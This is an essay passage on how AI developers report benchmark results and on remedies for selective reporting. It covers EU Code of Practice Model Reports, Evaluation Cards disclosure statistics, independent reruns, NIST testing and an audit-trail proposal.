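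The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal force behind it because, although voluntary, it accompanies binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must submit a Model Report before releasing a model and update it as risks change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report should cover the model's behaviour, the risks and any external evaluations. The International Network notes that an appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

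These requirements are strong but cover only part of the problem. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes itself as "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It focuses on those risks, so it does little about a developer that exaggerates its lead in coding or hides a drop in Khmer scores by averaging across languages. The law firm Kennedys also points out that the report goes to the AI Office. A regulator can therefore question a developer's choices, but someone reading the release announcement may not see the evidence or be able to tell whether the developer followed the Code.

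Consumer protection law can reach ordinary product claims, as the Workado case showed, but that order binds only one company.

### Shared formats for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, is trying to make published results easier to compare. In February 2026 it launched Every Eval Ever, a shared database that accepts results from both developers and outside evaluators, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A second project turns those results into standard records of who ran each test, with what settings, and how the score compares with others.

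Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, applied this format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. When a developer and an outside group both reported a result, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. These figures probably understate disclosure somewhat, because developers may have given some details in footnotes that never reached the database.

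The project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, now covers more results and reports that 78% of them leave out at least one relevant detail, most often the limit on output length or the settings for choosing tokens. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the two may be based on different definitions, so the drop isn't good evidence that reporting has improved.

The format can also correct labels that are too broad. In one example, Reuel and colleagues' system traces a GPT-5 score of 99.4% on "MATH" to a specific test, MATH-500, and to the organisation that ran it. However, the format covers only what evaluators publish, and the team leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. A card can show that a score was published without its temperature setting, but not that the developer ran 15 other benchmarks without reporting them.

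### Independent reruns

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* advises readers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact". The most direct check is an independent rerun, but few exist. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark they examined.

When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond came close to the published scores, but they covered eight leading models on one simple multiple-choice test, whereas the database covers hundreds of benchmarks and many kinds of harness. Without the missing settings, nobody can tell how many of the differences come from selection and how many from ordinary changes in method.

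Publishing the settings doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a test. In its housing evaluation, NFHA noted that a provider might withdraw the model used as a judge, which would leave evaluators unable to run the test in the same way.

Outsiders can also choose the tests. In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, for which it supplies the test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The data isn't available to models in advance, and the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A developer therefore can't pick the questions or train on them beforehand. It could still leave a bad result out of its announcement, but that would achieve little if the testers published the result.

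### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposed a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in a November 2026 article accepted by Communications of the ACM, a computing journal. Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should say how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its creators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They should also report the score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

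When a benchmark may be contaminated, the most useful disclosure is a second score, covering only problems with no sign of memorisation. Readers of a footnote about contamination know that a score may be too high, but not by how much. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the SWE-Bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. A second score would have shown whether memorisation had affected the result.

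Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't explain in the announcement what was in the test or how the company had checked it. An audit trail would at least let readers judge what kind of coding the score represents.

The disclosure rule is still a proposal. Leaderboard operators could enforce it by refusing scores that come without a record of the choices behind them, but developers could still publish those scores on their own websites. Buyers may have more influence because they can demand this record before signing a contract.

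### Documenting a choice or preventing it

Most of these remedies attach information to published scores. They help with exclusions and averages, because the missing items or languages belong to a score that readers can see. They help much less with the choice of benchmarks, because an unpublished score has no card or audit trail.

| Remedy | Who enforces it | Is it followed? | Effect on selection |
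|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft guidance | Nobody | Not yet final | Documents it |
| International Network guidance | Nobody | Unclear | Limits it through preregistration |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, through the AI Act | Hard to see from outside | Lets a regulator question it |
| Evaluation Cards | Nobody | Most results lack details | Documents it |
| Independent reruns | The outside tester | Rare | Prevents it if the tester chooses the tests and publishes the results |
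| Ganhotra's audit trail | Nobody yet | Not in general use | Documents it, and partly corrects it with a second score |

Preregistration works only if someone compares the final report with the original list of tests. Otherwise a developer can register 20 tests and publish five without anyone noticing.

### Cost, secrecy and overload

Most of the information in the disclosure list costs a developer little to publish, because it already has the data. Repeated runs are the main exception. Take the earlier example of a 500-item benchmark on which the model's inconsistency contributes 0.10 to the variance per item and the choice of questions contributes 0.06. The standard error of the score is:

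√((0.10 / number of runs + 0.06) / 500)

This is 1.8 points for one run and 1.3 for five, and it never falls below 1.1 however many runs the developer does, so a few runs provide most of the benefit. A developer who can't afford five runs can repeat a random sample of the items to estimate how often the model's answers change. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, also says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risks and likely impact, so a small developer with a low-risk product could reasonably publish less.

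A more serious concern is that disclosure could expose private test items to contamination. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially, and should also withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons.

The disclosure list doesn't require the text of any question. A developer can give each question a code number and publish the verdicts, the exclusions and a general reason for each exclusion, such as "grader inconsistent". ISED suggests describing how evaluators created and checked the questions, perhaps with a few artificial examples, and sharing sensitive details only with trusted institutions. The public would then have to rely on those institutions to confirm that the exclusions were justified.

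Few people will read 20 benchmark results, 800 safety verdicts and a table of scores by language, but one line next to each headline score can give the most important facts. For Heron 2's lead, that line could be "5 of 20 benchmarks shown; average lead on all 20: 0.25 points". The full tables can go in a separate file, since everyone benefits even if only a few specialists check them. Evaluation Cards takes a similar approach, with separate views for researchers and for people who work on policy.

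### Running fewer tests

The hardest objection to a duty to publish everything is that developers can avoid it by running fewer tests. A developer that fears a bad result in Khmer can skip testing in Khmer, which would leave the public knowing less than before.

A report can cover only a few benchmarks without misleading readers, as long as its conclusions are limited to what those benchmarks test. If a developer commits to five benchmarks in advance, runs only those and reports every result, chance is as likely to lower the reported scores as to raise them.

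However, a developer usually knows its model's strengths before it writes the list, from earlier versions or informal trials. In the earlier example of two models that are equally good on average, the true difference between them varied across 20 benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that knew these differences exactly could choose its five best benchmarks in advance:

average true lead ≈ 1.21 × 3 ≈ 3.6 points

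Preregistration wouldn't reduce this lead, because the developer chose the benchmarks before running the tests. An independent rerun of the same five benchmarks would confirm the lead.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to choose at least part of the list of benchmarks and languages. Regulators, large buyers or a group of researchers could name a common set that every developer reports, and developers could add others. If the questions in the common set were public, developers would soon train for them, so an outside body would have to keep them private or replace them regularly. That body would also know how many versions of a model each developer had submitted, and could publish the number next to the score.
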